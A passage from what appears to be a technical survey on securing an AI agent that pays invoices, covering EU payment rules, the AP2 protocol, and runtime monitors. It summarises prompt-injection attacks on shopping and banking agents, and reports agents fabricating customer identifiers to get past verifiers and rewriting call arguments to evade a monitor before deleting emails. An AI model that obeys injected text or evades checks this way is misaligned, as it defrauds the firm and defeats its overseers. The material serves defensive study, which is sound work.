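| The response gets lost | Keep the amount reserved and ask a person | An idempotency key or a reliable lookup |
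| A delayed payment arrives after its replacement | Never send a replacement | A cancellation that blocks late delivery |

The firm's own daily cap is therefore easy to enforce, provided every payment goes through one ledger. Lost responses are harder to handle. If the bank has neither idempotency keys nor a reliable lookup, no software on the firm's side can guarantee both that Acme gets paid and that it gets paid only once. For such providers, AID-Guard leaves the reservation charged until a person or a separate process finds out what happened.

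That person shouldn't treat the first statement without the payment as proof that it wasn't made, because it may still be on its way. In the meantime, €1,200 of Acme's daily cap remains unavailable. An attacker who can interrupt the connection to the bank could use this to block legitimate payments one after another. Tong and colleagues don't claim to prevent such denial of service. For most firms, a late payment is easier to correct than a duplicate.

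## Consent and limits inside payment and account systems

Besides the firm's monitor, banks, card networks and account services have their own controls on actions such as the €1,200 payment. Most of these controls ask the customer to confirm a specific action, and they are designed for a person who reads a screen first. When an agent prepares the payment, that person may not know where the details came from. If the agent can also complete the confirmation, the payment can go through without consent from anyone independent of the agent.

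### A code for one amount and one payee

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the EU's rules for strong customer authentication. The customer must supply at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). This generates an authentication code that the bank accepts only once.

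For online payments, Article 5 adds dynamic linking, which ties the authentication code to one amount and one payee. The bank must tell the payer both and reject the code if either changes. It must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. If a clerk approves €1,200 to Acme and compromised software then changes the amount to €1,900, the code no longer works. Commit-time authorisation applies the same idea to conditions that dynamic linking does not cover, such as the invoice number or whether the goods arrived.

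If the clerk approves a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees, but the regulation does not mention each payee's share. Under a literal reading, the amounts in a batch of €1,200 to Acme and €300 to Birch could be swapped without affecting the code. A bank can tie the code to every line of the batch, and the firm should ask whether its bank does.

The bank may also skip strong authentication altogether in several cases:

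- The payee is on a list of trusted payees that the customer created at the bank.
- The payment continues a series with the same amount and payee.
- The payment is at most €30 and within a limit on the number or total of such payments.
- The bank rates the payment as low-risk, and the amount and the bank's fraud rate are below set limits.
- A business pays through a dedicated system that the authorities consider at least as secure.

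If Acme is on the trusted list, or if the agent pays through a corporate connection, the €1,200 payment may go through without a code. The firm therefore can't rely on the bank's authentication in place of its own €1,000 approval threshold.

If an agent runs on the computer that the clerk uses for both banking and authentication, the code no longer proves that the clerk approved the payment, because a compromised agent may be able to approve its own. The European Commission requires safeguards for devices shared in this way, such as separate secure environments. A simpler option is for the clerk to confirm payments on a device that the agent cannot control.

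### Checking the payee's name

Dynamic linking does not help if the account number was already wrong when the clerk approved it. A separate EU law, Regulation 2024/886, has required banks in the euro area to offer verification of the payee since October 2025. Before the customer authorises a transfer, the bank compares the payee's name with the name on the destination account and reports a match, a near match or no match. The customer can go ahead even if the names do not match.

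Checking that the payee's name matches the account is useful against an invoice with forged bank details. If the clerk enters "Acme Ltd" with the attacker's account number, the bank should report that the name doesn't match. But if the agent takes both the name and the number from the invoice, the attacker can supply a matching pair, such as "Acme Services" and an account in that name. The firm's monitor should therefore take the name from the payee directory.

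The firm must also decide how the agent responds to a warning. An agent that treats "no match" as a formatting problem may change the name until it matches. A near match is especially risky because the bank returns the name on the account, which the agent can copy. The monitor should hold the payment for a person to review after any result other than a match. Business customers can opt out of the check when they submit payments in bulk, which would remove the warning.

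### Holds and later capture

If Acme accepts cards, the firm can pay in two stages. The card issuer first places a hold on €1,200 of the firm's available funds or credit. Acme later captures the payment, for example when it ships the goods. Until then, Acme can cancel the hold without having to refund anything.

When the final amount is unknown, EU law allows the issuer to block funds only if the payer has consented to the exact amount of the block. Under the European Commission's rules, the authentication code is then specific to that amount. A code for a €1,200 block would not cover a €1,500 charge, so the extra €300 would need a new approval.

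The monitor should count the hold against Acme's daily cap immediately, as it would any other reservation, and should not count the capture as a second payment. If Acme captures only €1,000, the monitor can release the other €200 only after confirming that no further capture will follow.

A hold gives the firm time to notice a mistake, but the firm may not be able to stop the payment. Acme decides when to capture the held funds, and a dishonest merchant could capture them immediately. The firm would then have to request a refund or dispute the charge through its card issuer.

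### Narrow permissions and fresh logins

OAuth can also express consent to a particular payment. An extension from 2023, RFC 9396, replaces broad permissions such as "make payments" with structured details. Adapted to the firm, a request might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "1200.00"},
  "creditorName": "Acme Ltd",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "[Acme's account number]"}
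}
```

The bank shows the payment details to the clerk and issues an access token that carries the version the clerk approved. When the agent presents the token, the bank compares the requested payment with those details. RFC 9396 defines how the details are structured, but each bank decides which fields exist and what they mean. The firm should check that its bank enforces every field. It should also check that the bank accepts the token for only one payment, because the standard does not make tokens single-use.

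Changes to an account need similar protection. An attacker who replaces the contact email may be able to reset the password and then approve payments as the clerk. Many services therefore require step-up authentication, a fresh or stronger login before a sensitive change. Another OAuth extension, RFC 9470, lets a service reject a request if the user's login is too old or too weak and specify the login it requires.

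The European Commission requires strong authentication whenever a bank customer creates or changes a list of trusted payees. The general rules also require it for other remote actions that carry a risk of fraud. Changing an email address or password could well count as such an action, but the regulation does not list either one.

A fresh login shows that the clerk is probably present, but not which change the clerk wants, unless the confirmation screen names the old and new values. The agent could wait for the clerk to log in for an ordinary task and then submit a change of payee in the same session. A login at the bank also does not protect the supplier records in the firm's own accounting software, where the agent might look up Acme's account number.

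### Paying for one basket with AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an attempt to adapt consent to agents. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, AP2's standardisation will continue at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. Version 0.2 appeared in April 2026. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) analysed that version in *Beyond the Mandate* and found no complete public deployment to test.

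AP2 uses signed records called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and the Payment Mandate covers how much they pay, to whom and with which card or account. In "human present" mode, the user approves one finished basket. If Acme presented its €1,200 invoice as an AP2 checkout, the payment would go as follows:

1. The agent assembles the order, and Acme signs a checkout with the items and the price.
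2. The agent asks the credential provider (a digital wallet, for example) which payment methods are available, and selects one.
3. The agent drafts both mandates. A trusted screen, which must not use a language model, shows them to the clerk, who authenticates and approves. The software behind the screen then signs them.
4. The credential provider, and the card network if there is one, checks the Payment Mandate. The provider then issues a token for this payment.
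5. Acme checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout it signed, and starts the payment.
6. Acme's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. Acme and the processor return signed receipts.

A hash of the signed checkout links the two mandates:

$$\text{checkout\_hash} = \text{transaction\_id} = H(\text{signed checkout})$$

The Checkout Mandate contains the first value and the Payment Mandate contains the second. If Acme issues a new checkout for €1,900, the hash changes and the old mandates no longer match. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which can carry AP2 mandates, also requires the Checkout Mandate to include the merchant's signature, so the shopping platform's signature covers what Acme signed.

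AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires fixed code to perform all of these checks, even if a language model handles the rest of the merchant's or processor's communication. AP2 is therefore similar to a monitor divided among several companies, each of which still has to implement its part correctly.

The controls catch different problems with the €1,200 payment:

| Problem | Dynamic linking | Payee name check | AP2 with one basket |
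|---|---|---|---|
| The amount becomes €1,900 after approval | Caught | Not covered | Caught |
| The payee changes after approval | Caught | Not covered | Caught |
| A forged invoice pairs Acme's name with the attacker's account | Missed | Warning | Missed, unless the clerk spots the wrong merchant |
| Acme bills for goods that never arrived | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The clerk approves two copies of the invoice | Missed | Missed | Missed |

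Somebody approved the payment in each of the bottom three rows. The signature isn't always the clerk's own, because AP2 lets the agent's provider sign with its own key after the provider's trusted screen records the user's consent. The merchant and wallet then have to trust the provider's record of what the clerk saw and approved.

### Approving limits instead of a basket

In AP2's "human not present" mode, the user signs open mandates before a basket exists. These contain limits and the agent's public key. When the agent later finds a basket, it signs closed mandates with its own key and sends both sets of mandates to the verifying companies, which check the agent's signature and whether the purchase is within the limits.

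A closed mandate for the €1,200 invoice records consent to one particular checkout. An open mandate such as "pay Acme up to €2,000 today" also permits a €1,900 purchase that the clerk has never seen. The merchant can ask the user to return and approve the final basket, but the protocol doesn't require this for every purchase.

Open Payment Mandates can limit the payee, the payment method, the amount of each payment, the total budget, the dates and how often the agent may pay. The firm could express its daily cap by signing a new mandate for each payee every day, with a budget of €2,000. AP2 requires whoever checks the budget to add each new payment to the total already spent under that mandate. If the mandate allows cards from two wallets, both would need to share the running total.

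Unclear units could also lead the firm to set the wrong limit. The documentation defines payment amounts in cents, so €1,200 is 120000. It doesn't state a unit for the budget field, but the example there, "1000.00", looks like whole dollars. If the firm entered its €2,000 budget as 200000 and the wallet read the number as euros, the cap would be €200,000. The firm should test the limit with its provider before relying on it.

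AP2's rule against using an open mandate twice is weaker than it should be. The agent must not sign overlapping purchases until it receives a receipt that rejects the first, but the credential provider and network don't have to reject the overlap, though they may. If they don't, the rule depends on the agent's compliance, even though AP2's guidance elsewhere is to treat every agent as a potential attacker. The firm should therefore choose a provider that enforces single use, or make the reservation itself.

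### Tests of AP2 shopping agents

According to AP2's documentation, prompt injection may lead an agent to choose a bad product, but limits bound the damage. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a human-present shopping system with four Gemini-2.5-Flash agents to test how easily an attacker can influence that choice. Each trial used the same request for outdoor basketball shoes. With ordinary product descriptions, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first in ten trials. When the attacker's product description contained an instruction to rank that product first, the agent did so in all ten trials.

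In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to obtain someone else's payment information and succeeded twice. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The ranking result is clearer, but a high ranking does not necessarily lead to a purchase.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, followed attacks further into the payment process. They assumed an honest user and a malicious merchant who controls the product text. Using the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents specify, they tested three kinds of attack:

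| What the merchant's text makes the agent do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Look up another user's payment methods | 90% |
| Build a basket that differs from what the user saw | 56% |
| Choose a more expensive product because of a factual claim | 73.3% |

The third attack is the hardest to filter because the text contains no instruction. For example, a supplier's catalogue might state that a €900 part is out of stock, so the agent orders the €1,200 version. The item and price match the listing, and every signature is valid. This attack worked to some extent on all 17 Google models in the study. One of the two models from other companies was much more resistant, at 1.2%, so choosing a more resistant model may help.

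Louck and colleagues also found that the sample agent for human-present purchases set no limits. AP2's software treats an empty list of limits as having no violations. A developer who starts from this sample therefore gets only one of the protections that the documentation relies on, the user's final approval. The sample agent for human-not-present purchases did set limits on the payee and amount.

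Limits would not have prevented the first attack, because in a human-present purchase the agent looks up payment methods before the user has signed any mandate, when there are no limits to check. The attack exposes labels such as "Mastercard ending in 4242" but does not by itself spend money.

The researchers' defence, A-VIP, ties each lookup to the current user's session and compares every item in the basket with the listing. In tests, these checks blocked the first two attacks and no legitimate requests. A-VIP cannot verify the supplier's claim in the third attack, so it asks the user to confirm spending that the original request did not authorise. The clerk has fewer purchases to confirm if they state a budget in advance. A budget of €1,000 would catch the switch from €900 to €1,200, but one of €2,000 would not.

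The attack rates are per call, so they describe what the agent did, not how often a person would have approved the final screen.

### A valid signature on the wrong limit

Even a careful approval may not help if the screen describes the limits badly. Aviv and colleagues demonstrate this with a user who wants one camera for at most $50. The user will not be present for the purchase, so an agent drafts the limits and a second agent compares them with the request. An earlier update to the second agent's prompt lets it accept a higher limit if the context seems to justify one.

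The merchant's catalogue states that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom" and that the payee will be known at checkout. Its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The first agent copies the range into the mandate and leaves out the payee restriction, and the second agent does not object. The screen describes a camera that should cost $50 and presents the $80 ceiling as headroom. The user approves, and the merchant later charges $80 for the same camera.

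Every later check succeeds because $80 is within the signed limit. Similarly, an invoice for €1,200 could lead the clerk to sign a limit of €1,900 to cover supposed delivery costs. Aviv and colleagues recommend that fixed code reject any maximum above the amount the user requested. They also recommend that the screen show the exact maximum and clearly state when the payee is unrestricted. The code's check works if the clerk's original figure reaches it without passing through the agent.

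In another demonstration, several companies share a tool server, and a merchant registers a pricing tool there under a name that resembles the official one. Some of the shopping agent's requests go to this tool by mistake, which reveals the identifiers of live transactions. The merchant then uses an identifier to call functions that only the credential provider should use. The credential provider accepts the calls because they arrive over a trusted connection. The remedy is to bind each tool to one server and sign each call with the caller's identity and role.

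These are two of five demonstrations on the team's own testbed, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how common they would be. The paper lists 48 threats and rates eight as high-risk. Each rating averages a conventional severity score with a score for features such as autonomy and tool use. As a result, misleading text before signing scores 7.2, just above the high-risk threshold of 7.0, while replaying a mandate scores at most 6.7 in the two setups compared, despite its higher conventional severity. That lower score is not a good reason for a firm that mainly fears duplicate payments to treat replay as a minor threat.

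### Evidence after the payment

AP2's mandates and receipts can also serve as evidence in a dispute. Card networks have their own schemes for this, such as Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which Louck and colleagues describe as proof, after the event, of what a user authorised. It could help establish whether the clerk approved €1,200 or €1,900, but on this description it does not stop the payment. AP2 also requires the wallet and merchant to check the mandate before the payment proceeds. Neither scheme checks whether the supplier's claims were true.

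AP2 leaves the resolution of disputes to others, so a signed mandate does not by itself assign the loss. For payments in the EU, the main liability rules are in Directive 2015/2366. Together with the rules on payee verification, they settle some cases:

| What happened | Who normally bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief made a payment that nobody at the firm authorised | The bank, with exceptions such as fraud or gross negligence by the customer |
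| The clerk approved the wrong account number despite a correct warning | The firm, although the bank must help try to recover the money |
| The bank failed to perform a required name check, and the money went to the wrong payee | The bank |
| The clerk approved a convincing fake invoice | Usually the firm |
| A misled agent paid with credentials that the firm had given it | Unclear, and likely to depend on the contract and the authority the firm gave the agent |

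If the bank did not require strong authentication, the payer generally bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless the payer acted fraudulently. The directive lets business customers and their banks agree to different terms on this point, so a business's liability may depend on its contract. In November 2025, EU lawmakers reached a provisional agreement on replacement rules, which will change some of these provisions once they apply.

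Under the directive, a bank's record that someone used a payment instrument is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. A signed AP2 mandate would be stronger evidence because it identifies the amount and payee. To show what the clerk understood, the firm or bank would also need a record of what the screen showed, including any warning about the payee's name and any explanation from the agent or merchant.

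## Attacks that stay within the rules

Even if the monitor checks every payment correctly, an attacker can influence which permitted payments the agent requests. AID-Guard blocked every attack in its direct test because the approval listed the exact calls for the task. The firm's much looser standing rules permit thousands of combinations of payee, amount and timing, and text in an invoice may steer the agent towards a harmful one. If a judge rules on doubtful payments, the attacker can also adapt the text to mislead the judge.

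### The most the firm can lose

Let $B$ be the balance, $n$ the number of approved payees and $c$ the daily cap for each. The most that can leave the account in one day is

$$L = \min(B,\ nc) = \min(10{,}000,\ 5 \times 2{,}000) = 10{,}000.$$

The agent can therefore spend the whole balance, even without approval, by paying each supplier €1,000 twice.

An overall daily cap $G$ changes the bound to $\min(B, nc, G)$. The firm can also limit the total that goes out without approval, which catches split payments as well:

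| Additional rule | Most that can leave without approval | Most that can leave if a manager approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Overall cap of €3,000 a day | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| At most €1,000 a day per payee without approval | €5,000 | €10,000 |
| At most €1,000 a day in total without approval | €1,000 | €10,000 |
| Overall cap of €3,000, with at most €1,000 of it unapproved | €1,000 | €3,000 |

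An overall cap works only if every payment counts towards the same total. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that budgets on separately issued permissions do not create a global budget. For example, ten permissions with a budget of €1,000 each still allow €10,000 of spending in total.

These bounds are per day. If the firm tops up the account every night and takes five days to notice a problem, it could lose €50,000 under the original rules and €15,000 with the €3,000 cap. The right cap therefore depends partly on how often the firm checks its bank statements.

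The attacker may receive much less than the firm pays out. All five payees are real suppliers, so an outsider gains nothing directly from an unwanted payment to Birch, and Birch will probably return it. A dishonest supplier can collect at most €2,000 a day, or €40,000 over 20 working days. If Acme normally bills €1,200 a month, a monthly cap of €2,000 would limit this kind of fraud far better than the daily one.

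### Comparing the agent with one that ignores injections

A loss bound doesn't show whether an attacker influenced a particular payment. Forbidding all influence would be too strict, because an agent that pays invoices has to take the amount from the invoice. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor. The reference agent reads the same kinds of content as data, but it never obeys instructions in untrusted content.

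The agent has relative integrity if an attacker cannot make it do anything that the attacker couldn't also make the reference agent do, perhaps by sending a different invoice. For a run $\tau$, let $T(\tau)$ be the list of trusted inputs, such as the clerk's request. Let $TE(\tau)$ be the trusted inputs and the effects together, in the order they occur. Relative integrity requires, for any two runs $\tau$ and $\tau'$ of the agent,

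$$T(\tau)=T(\tau') \wedge TE(\tau)\neq TE(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\,\hat\tau : TE(\hat\tau)=TE(\tau),$$

where $\hat\tau$ is a run of the reference agent that starts with the same memory and trusted inputs. The left side means that the agent behaved differently although the trusted inputs were the same, so something else changed the outcome, normally the attacker's content. The right side requires the reference agent to be capable of the same behaviour.

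Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay Acme's latest invoice, which is for €600 and needs no approval. The plan makes one payment, for the amount on the invoice, to the account on file. With a monitor that allows every call, the definition gives these results:

| What the attacker's text causes | Could the reference agent do the same? | Relative integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays €900 instead of €600 | Yes, if the invoice stated €900 | Holds |
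| The agent pays a different account | No, the plan uses the account on file | Fails |
| The agent pays Acme €600 twice | No, the plan pays once | Fails |
| The agent deletes the email with the invoice | No, the plan deletes nothing | Fails |

Relative integrity allows an inflated amount, which the attacker could also have achieved with an ordinary false invoice. The weakness is in the plan, which relies on the invoice for the amount. In Dongol's example, the plan also takes the payee from the invoice, so redirecting the payment to the attacker does not violate relative integrity either. The firm has to fix such weaknesses in the plan, for example by looking up the payee in its directory.

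The proof for the double payment works by counting payments. The reference agent can make at most one payment in a run. The injected run contains two, so no run of the reference agent can match it.

The order of events can also be the only sign of an attack. If the clerk cancels the task and injected text makes the agent pay afterward, the inputs and effects may be the same as in a run that paid just before the cancellation. By contrast, an agent with a bug that makes it send the same two payments regardless of what is in the invoice has relative integrity, because the attacker's content doesn't affect the payments.

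### A second payment to a listed supplier

Dongol's earlier paper, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, applies the comparison with a reference agent to leaks. An agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can use it to distinguish two possible values of the user's private data, some input would also distinguish them through the reference agent. This definition does not cover unwanted actions that leak nothing.

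A banking task from AgentDojo shows why the firm needs both tests. A bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well, and the agent makes both payments. The attacker learns nothing new from the extra payment, so the agent is relatively secure. But it lacks relative integrity, because the plan included only one payment.

Dongol analyses two fixes for this task. Withdrawing the payment tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted content prevents the extra payment, but also prevents the agent from paying the bill. A list of approved payees lets the agent pay the bill and provably stops any injected payment to an account not on the list, but it does not stop a second payment to an approved biller.

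The firm's caps only loosely limit such repeats. The agent could pay Acme's €600 invoice three times before the daily cap stopped a fourth payment. It could also pay each of the other four suppliers €600 three times, so one €600 invoice could lead to €9,000 in payments. To prevent this, the firm has to tie each payment to a particular invoice or confirmation, as CapLease does.

### Using up a limit

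A budget limits how many calls an agent makes or how much money leaves an account, but not which calls use the budget. In one example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the agent is allowed to send only one message. It sends an injected message first, so the monitor refuses the reply that the user wanted. A general approval for a tool has the same flaw, because an injected call can use the approval before the planned call does.

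The paper's examples concern messages, but payment caps work the same way. Suppose an attacker's text leads the agent to pay Acme €900. Only €1,100 of Acme's cap remains, so the genuine €1,200 invoice has to wait until the next day. An overall cap makes genuine payments easier to block, since €3,000 of unwanted payments to any of the suppliers would stop payments to all five. The firm should therefore set the cap somewhat above the total it pays on its busiest normal day.

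In the paper's model, an agent can avoid the problem by using its budget before it reads anything untrusted. That rarely suits a payment agent, which has to read the invoice first. Having the user approve the exact call works better, because an injected call can then only do what the user has already approved, perhaps slightly earlier than planned. In the messaging example, the agent eventually sends every approved reply and nothing else, provided the model does not keep obeying injections forever.

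The firm can also reserve room under the caps when a manager approves a payment. If the monitor reserves €1,200 for Acme, it will refuse the unwanted €900 payment, because the total would be €2,100.

### When a model checks the customer's identity

An agent that manages customer accounts can pass the tests for leaks and integrity and still be unsafe. In Dongol's example, a support agent uses a model to check whether a customer's email contains the right credential, then sends the order details if the answer is yes. An attacker finds one email that the model accepts for every customer.

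The leak test does not detect this attack because the reference agent also reveals whether a guessed credential is correct. The integrity test does not detect it because an honest customer with the right credential would receive the same reply. However, no single email could obtain two customers' details from the reference agent. Dongol's stricter property, relative robustness, requires the same runs of the reference agent to reproduce both the leak and the effects. The support agent has this property exactly when its model never accepts the same email for two different valid credentials.

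Models sometimes fail in this way. In Tensor Trust, an online game, players write prompts to protect an account with a secret code. One short input got past 43 players' defences, although each defence accepted its own code and refused a wrong guess. Dongol selected these 43 because the input worked on them, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. A simple repair is to have the model extract the credential from the email and have fixed code compare it with the one on file.

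The proofs about these agents are machine-checked, but they cover small models of the systems, not the deployed software. They also require the planner to fix its plan before the agent reads untrusted content. If a model chooses each step as it goes, there is no plan for a reference agent to follow. *Causality Laundering* explains that refusals can reveal information, so blocking an action does not always end an attack.

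### Sequences of ordinary calls

Some attacks spread the harm over several calls that each look routine. For example, an agent might copy a false claim of approval from a supplier's document into the firm's notes, and a later task might treat the note as a real approval. Zhang and colleagues' system, AGATE, checks who authorised each call and, separately, where its data came from.

Only the operator's settings or a genuine approval event can create a permission in AGATE, so a note cannot create one. An approval covers exact arguments and by default lasts for 30 minutes or three uses. For payments, the firm should lower the limit from three uses to one.

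AGATE traces data by storing fingerprints of 12-character pieces of the content the agent reads and checking outgoing calls for the same pieces. It also records recent targets and requires a new approval when a call repeats one. If the firm's software identifies the payee as the target, this rule would catch the second payment to Acme, even for a different amount. It would also hold the payment for a genuine second invoice, and it applies only within a single session.

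Models may be less likely to refuse attacks that resemble normal work. Without AGATE, agents carried out the attack in 12 of 46 runs (26%) when the text exposed the attack's purpose, and in 23 of 52 (44%) when the wording was routine. The refusal rate was 52% in the first group and 17% in the second. The groups contained different tasks, so the wording may explain only part of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues collected 153 records of attack sequences but do not report what share AGATE prevents, so their individual cases are more useful. In a refund task, the attacker used a file they controlled to claim that the user had permanently approved such refunds. When the operator had allowed no tools in advance, AGATE refused the refund because there was no real approval. If the operator had already allowed the refund tool in general, the approval check would have passed, leaving only the data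 check.

The data check is easier to evade. In a simulated mailbox task, AGATE blocked a call because the call's data matched an untrusted source. The agent then rewrote the arguments, and a later call to permanently delete emails went through.

Agents called the targeted tool in all 12 business tasks on a platform where AGATE could only record calls, but in only two on a platform where it could block them. One of those two calls went to the legitimate recipient. The platforms differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of blocking.

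AGATE also refused at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Five of the eight refusals involved legitimate reuse of content. Such refusals could be a serious nuisance for the firm, because paying an invoice usually means copying its reference number into the payment.

### Detecting attacks in recorded runs

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested rules about sequences on a larger scale. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that each build up to a harmful final step through ordinary tool calls. They used the monitor MonPoly, which evaluates rules that can refer to earlier events and the data in them. Five general rules each required earlier approval for one type of risky action, such as a transfer or a deletion.

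| Recorded runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC attack sequences | 71.8% of 483 |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 70.1% of 1,931 |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 29.3% of 123 |

These rules made little use of the sequence of actions, because AgentDojo never gives the user a turn to approve a proposed action. The approval is therefore always missing, and the monitor flags every action of a risky type. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. A firm that held every flagged payment would have to review most payments by hand.

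In STAC, only 11.8% of the sequences violated a rule before the harmful final step. A gate could still block that step, but an alert to a person would usually arrive too late.

A more specific rule did better on the banking tasks. It flags a transfer to payee $p$ if

$$\mathrm{transfer}(p) \wedge \neg\,\blacklozenge\,\mathrm{known}(p),$$

where $\blacklozenge$ means "at some earlier point". In other words, the payee has not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. Compared with a rule that flags every transfer without an approval, false alarms fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 43%. Like the firm's payee list, this rule cannot detect a second payment to a known supplier.

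The rule also depends on how the monitor decides which payees are known. Kekatos and colleagues added text to the recorded runs that listed the attacker's account in the format of a directory entry. The monitor then treated the account as known in 94% of the 403 attacks it had previously flagged. They fixed this by making the monitor accept only answers to lookups the agent had actually made. None of the altered attacks then escaped. The detection and false-alarm rates on the original runs did not change, so a test without this attack would have given both versions the same score.

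All these figures measure detection in recordings, not how many attacks a live monitor would prevent.

### False data from a trusted source

Accepting only account numbers that come from real lookups does not help if the payee directory itself is wrong. Suppose somebody replaces Acme's account number in the directory with the attacker's. The agent follows its plan, looks up Acme and requests the €1,200 payment, without any injected instruction. Acme is on the approved list and the amount is under the cap. The approval matches the exact account, because the approver's screen took the number from the same directory. Checking the record's version does not reveal the change if it happened before the approval.

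The reference agent would make the same payment, so relative integrity does not detect the problem either. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* assumes that attackers cannot write to trusted sources, so it does not count a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders as trusted. By the same reasoning, the firm shouldn't trust a directory if suppliers can edit their own bank details in it without review. Kekatos and colleagues state that their fix does not cover a compromised lookup tool.

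One false record exposes up to €2,000 a day, and five expose the whole €10,000. This money goes to the attacker instead of a real supplier, so the firm has little hope of a refund. The overall cap of €3,000 still holds because it depends only on the monitor's own total, not on the directory.

To detect a false record, the firm needs information from an independent source. The monitor can keep its own log of the account last used to pay each supplier and hold any payment to a different one. A clerk can then call the supplier to confirm the change, using a phone number from an old contract because whoever changed the account number may also have changed the phone number in the directory. The bank's name check is another independent source, but it would miss an account the attacker opened in a matching name.

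The firm could also cap payments to a changed account at €100 until Acme confirms it has received the money. This would reduce the potential loss from one false record from €2,000 to €100. If a supplier's details were false from the start, the monitor has no earlier account to compare them with, so new suppliers need the same phone call and cap.

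## What enforcement does to task completion

When the monitor refuses a payment, it prevents one bad effect, but the invoice is still unpaid. The agent may then stop, find a permitted way to finish or try another unsafe route. A test of a monitor should therefore count four things separately: unsafe effects, legitimate effects that the monitor blocked, completed tasks, and tasks completed safely. The €1,200 invoice could end in any of these ways:

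| What happens | Unsafe effect | Legitimate effect blocked | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a refusal, the agent requests approval and pays once | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent repeats the refused call until the run ends | No | No | No | No |
| The agent makes two payments of €600 instead | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The monitor overlooks a valid approval and the agent gives up | No | Yes | No | No |

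A monitor that refused every action would prevent all unsafe effects, but the agent would complete no tasks. Benign utility counts completed tasks regardless of how the agent completed them, so it doesn't show whether the agent acted safely. Benign utility stayed near the undefended level under Kairos but fell by at least 40% with AID-Guard's exact approvals.

### The verifier tax

Dantas and colleagues report that a monitor intercepted 94% of unsafe actions, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. They call this a "verifier tax" and attribute it to agents inventing user identifiers to get around the checks, then inventing new ones as the monitor blocked them. They give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single study.

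*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) covers τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with two small open models and three runs per task. In the protected versions, the model plans, proposes an action, and then acts as a verifier that approves or rejects the proposal, so approval depends on the model's judgment rather than on fixed code. After a rejection the agent can revise its proposal, but the system accepts the third version even if the verifier rejects it.

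With $R_i = 1$ if run $i$ completes its task and $V_i = 1$ if it contains a violation, the safe success rate over $n$ runs is

$$\mathrm{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i(1 - V_i).$$

The table compares agents without a verifier to agents whose verifier had the written policy:

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed, verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, verifier |
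|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The agents completed almost no tasks safely even without a verifier, so the verifier did not cause the low rates of safe completion. It did increase computing use, since the protected agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

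The 94% figure also applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in retail. It counts proposals, so three rejections in a row count as three interceptions even if the third version then goes through. Only 28 runs reached three straight rejections.

The audit found fabricated values in 93.7% of the same model's retail runs, which is hard to reconcile with a verifier that catches nearly everything. A possible reason is that the verifier's instructions require it to approve any tool that searches for customer data, because the agent needs them to identify the customer. In one published example, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. That run had no verifier, but one following these instructions would have approved the lookup. This looks more like a missing rule than the cat-and-mouse pattern that Dantas and colleagues describe, and the original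 study does not demonstrate that pattern.

Sah and colleagues also emphasise that agents rarely recover from a rejection, but the protected agents completed 18.7% of runs with a rejection and no tool error, compared with 21.3% of runs with neither. This suggests that most of the failures after a rejection would have happened anyway, although the comparison is rough because the two groups contain different tasks. The reported recovery rate of zero for GPT-OSS-20B after safety rejections in retail comes from three cases.

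### Fixed checks that raised task success

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that blocking can increase the number of completed tasks. It used the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed change, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures observed with gpt-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

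Their four gates are short programs that read the proposed call and the current database before a change:

- A cancellation must satisfy the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken.
- A baggage change must match the customer's allowance.
- The number of passengers cannot change.
- The agent must have read a record in the current session before changing it.

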